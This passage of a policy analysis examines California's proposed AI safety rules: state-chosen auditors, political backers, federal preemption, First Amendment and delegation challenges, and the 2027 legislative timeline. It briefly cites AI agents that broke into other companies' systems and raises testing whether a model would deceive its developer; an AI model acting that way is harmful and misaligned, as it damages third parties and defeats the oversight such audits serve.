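A better remedy is for the state to choose the verifier. According to CalMatters, the report proposes that lawmakers consider letting officials assign evaluations to auditors. An auditor would then not need to please the developer, though it might still worry about pleasing the state. Bullock noted that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects the auditors and who pays them. He found this encouraging, but these are among the most important choices in the scheme. A compulsory audit could give the public more confidence than is warranted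 if the developer selects, pays and can replace the auditor.

The report also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned computing cluster. If companies still chose their auditors, this would widen the price gap between a thorough, expensive audit and a cheap one. A flat charge on each developer would avoid that problem.

There are also few people who can do the work. CNBC describes the best-known evaluators as small groups, most of them non-profits. Experts also often move between government and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* lists Cuéllar, who had helped to lead the Working Group, as now at Anthropic, another of the writers as at Cal OES, and an adviser as at OpenAI. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers auditors who used to work on the same subject at the company, but an auditor who hopes to work there next year may be just as reluctant to offend it.

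### Who supports the change

Newsom said that Donald Trump's policy of leaving regulation to AI companies allowed "the fox to guard the henhouse". That description also fits much of SB 53, which Newsom signed. In his order, he explained the change by citing agents that had broken into other companies' systems and apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons. The break-ins support broader incident reports and better containment. The apparent bioweapon attempts are weaker evidence for biological standards, since an attempt does not show that a model gave useful help. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate in 2028, which may affect how he presents the plan.

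Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on state standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown powers, and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". His campaign had promised in *Artificial Intelligence* that rules would be made with input from industry but not captured by it. He will have to decide how much say developers get in writing the standards, because they know things about their models that state officials do not.

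OpenAI had moved somewhat towards stronger rules before the report appeared. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also endorsed a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said in the autumn that it was finalising contracts with assessors. Support for evaluators does not necessarily mean support for state standards, because a voluntary contract lets the company negotiate the evaluators' access and terms, which a state licence might not allow.

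Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. In 2024, Anthropic had argued that the state should strengthen companies' incentives instead of prescribing their safety practices. His statement is too general to show whether the company still holds that view.

*Trust but Verify* makes the strongest case for moving more slowly. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues still want companies to design their own risk management and public bodies to verify it, because rules written too early could lock in policies that do not work. They agree that SB 53 should not be the last word, and they want better evaluation and incident reporting. They disagree with the November report mainly over whether the state already knows enough to write minimum standards. It probably does for some subjects,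 such as protecting weights from theft, because computer security is a mature field. It knows much less about how to test whether a model would deceive its developer.

Other critics want the state to go faster or further. AVERI has urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers. CalMatters observed that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, not discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children. The report's coauthors replied that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later.

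Californians seem to favour compulsory testing. In a Carnegie Endowment survey that Jefferson Public Radio cites, about three in four said the government should require tests of advanced models. That gives state-set tests more public backing than a company's own rules have, but officials cannot learn from it how strict the tests should be.

### Federal law and the Constitution

Congress could override any of these designs, since a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to ask his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of those laws. He cannot repeal a California statute by executive order,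 so he needs Congress to act or a court to find that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

Federal lawyers might argue that California is interfering with trade between states. Developers seldom train a separate model for California, so the state's standards would affect customers everywhere, and a shutdown order might cut off a service in Texas. California could cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let it ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Registering auditors is a less likely target, because states have long licensed professions. Federal action therefore threatens the standards, the shutdown orders and the limits on AI research more than it threatens SB 813 or AB 1405.

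Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum that states can exceed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California could keep stricter rules if a federal law set only a minimum, but a law that also set a maximum could override them.

The First Amendment is a bigger threat to disclosure. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

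A developer could make a similar argument about SB 53, which requires it to explain its approach to catastrophic risk. California could answer that a framework mostly describes the company's own product and safety practices, which makes it closer to a product label than to an opinion on hate speech. A state standard that requires a developer to run a test or secure its weights is easier to defend against this argument because it regulates what the company does. SB 53, though lighter, could therefore be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a stricter law. Shutdown orders might face a different challenge if developers persuaded a court that a model's answers are protected speech.

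The limits on giving public power to private bodies matter most for the verifiers. California's courts generally require the Legislature to make the basic policy choices and to provide safeguards when it lets others fill in the details. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the California Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a mediator set the terms of a farm labour contract, subject to review by a public board and the courts. A law that had verifiers apply specific state standards, and officials review their findings, would have a good chance of passing the same test.

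The version in Newsom's order would be harder to defend, because a private verifier would decide which standards were adequate. The current version of SB 813 avoids this problem because developers can ignore a verifier's advice. If that advice becomes more binding, the state will have to write more of the standard itself.

### From recommendations to law

The November recommendations had no legal force when Newsom published them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Becerra could not sign any until January. A law passed in a regular session in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. One reason to want a special session is that its laws can take effect about three months after it ends.

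Compulsory verification also could not begin until there were qualified verifiers. The Government Operations Agency's criteria are due in May 2027, and organizations would then have to apply and meet them. State standards would take longer, since officials would first have to write them.

Scott Wiener will not be in the state Senate to carry the next bill because voters have elected him to Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. If Congress passes his bill, its wording could determine how much of California's law remains in force.
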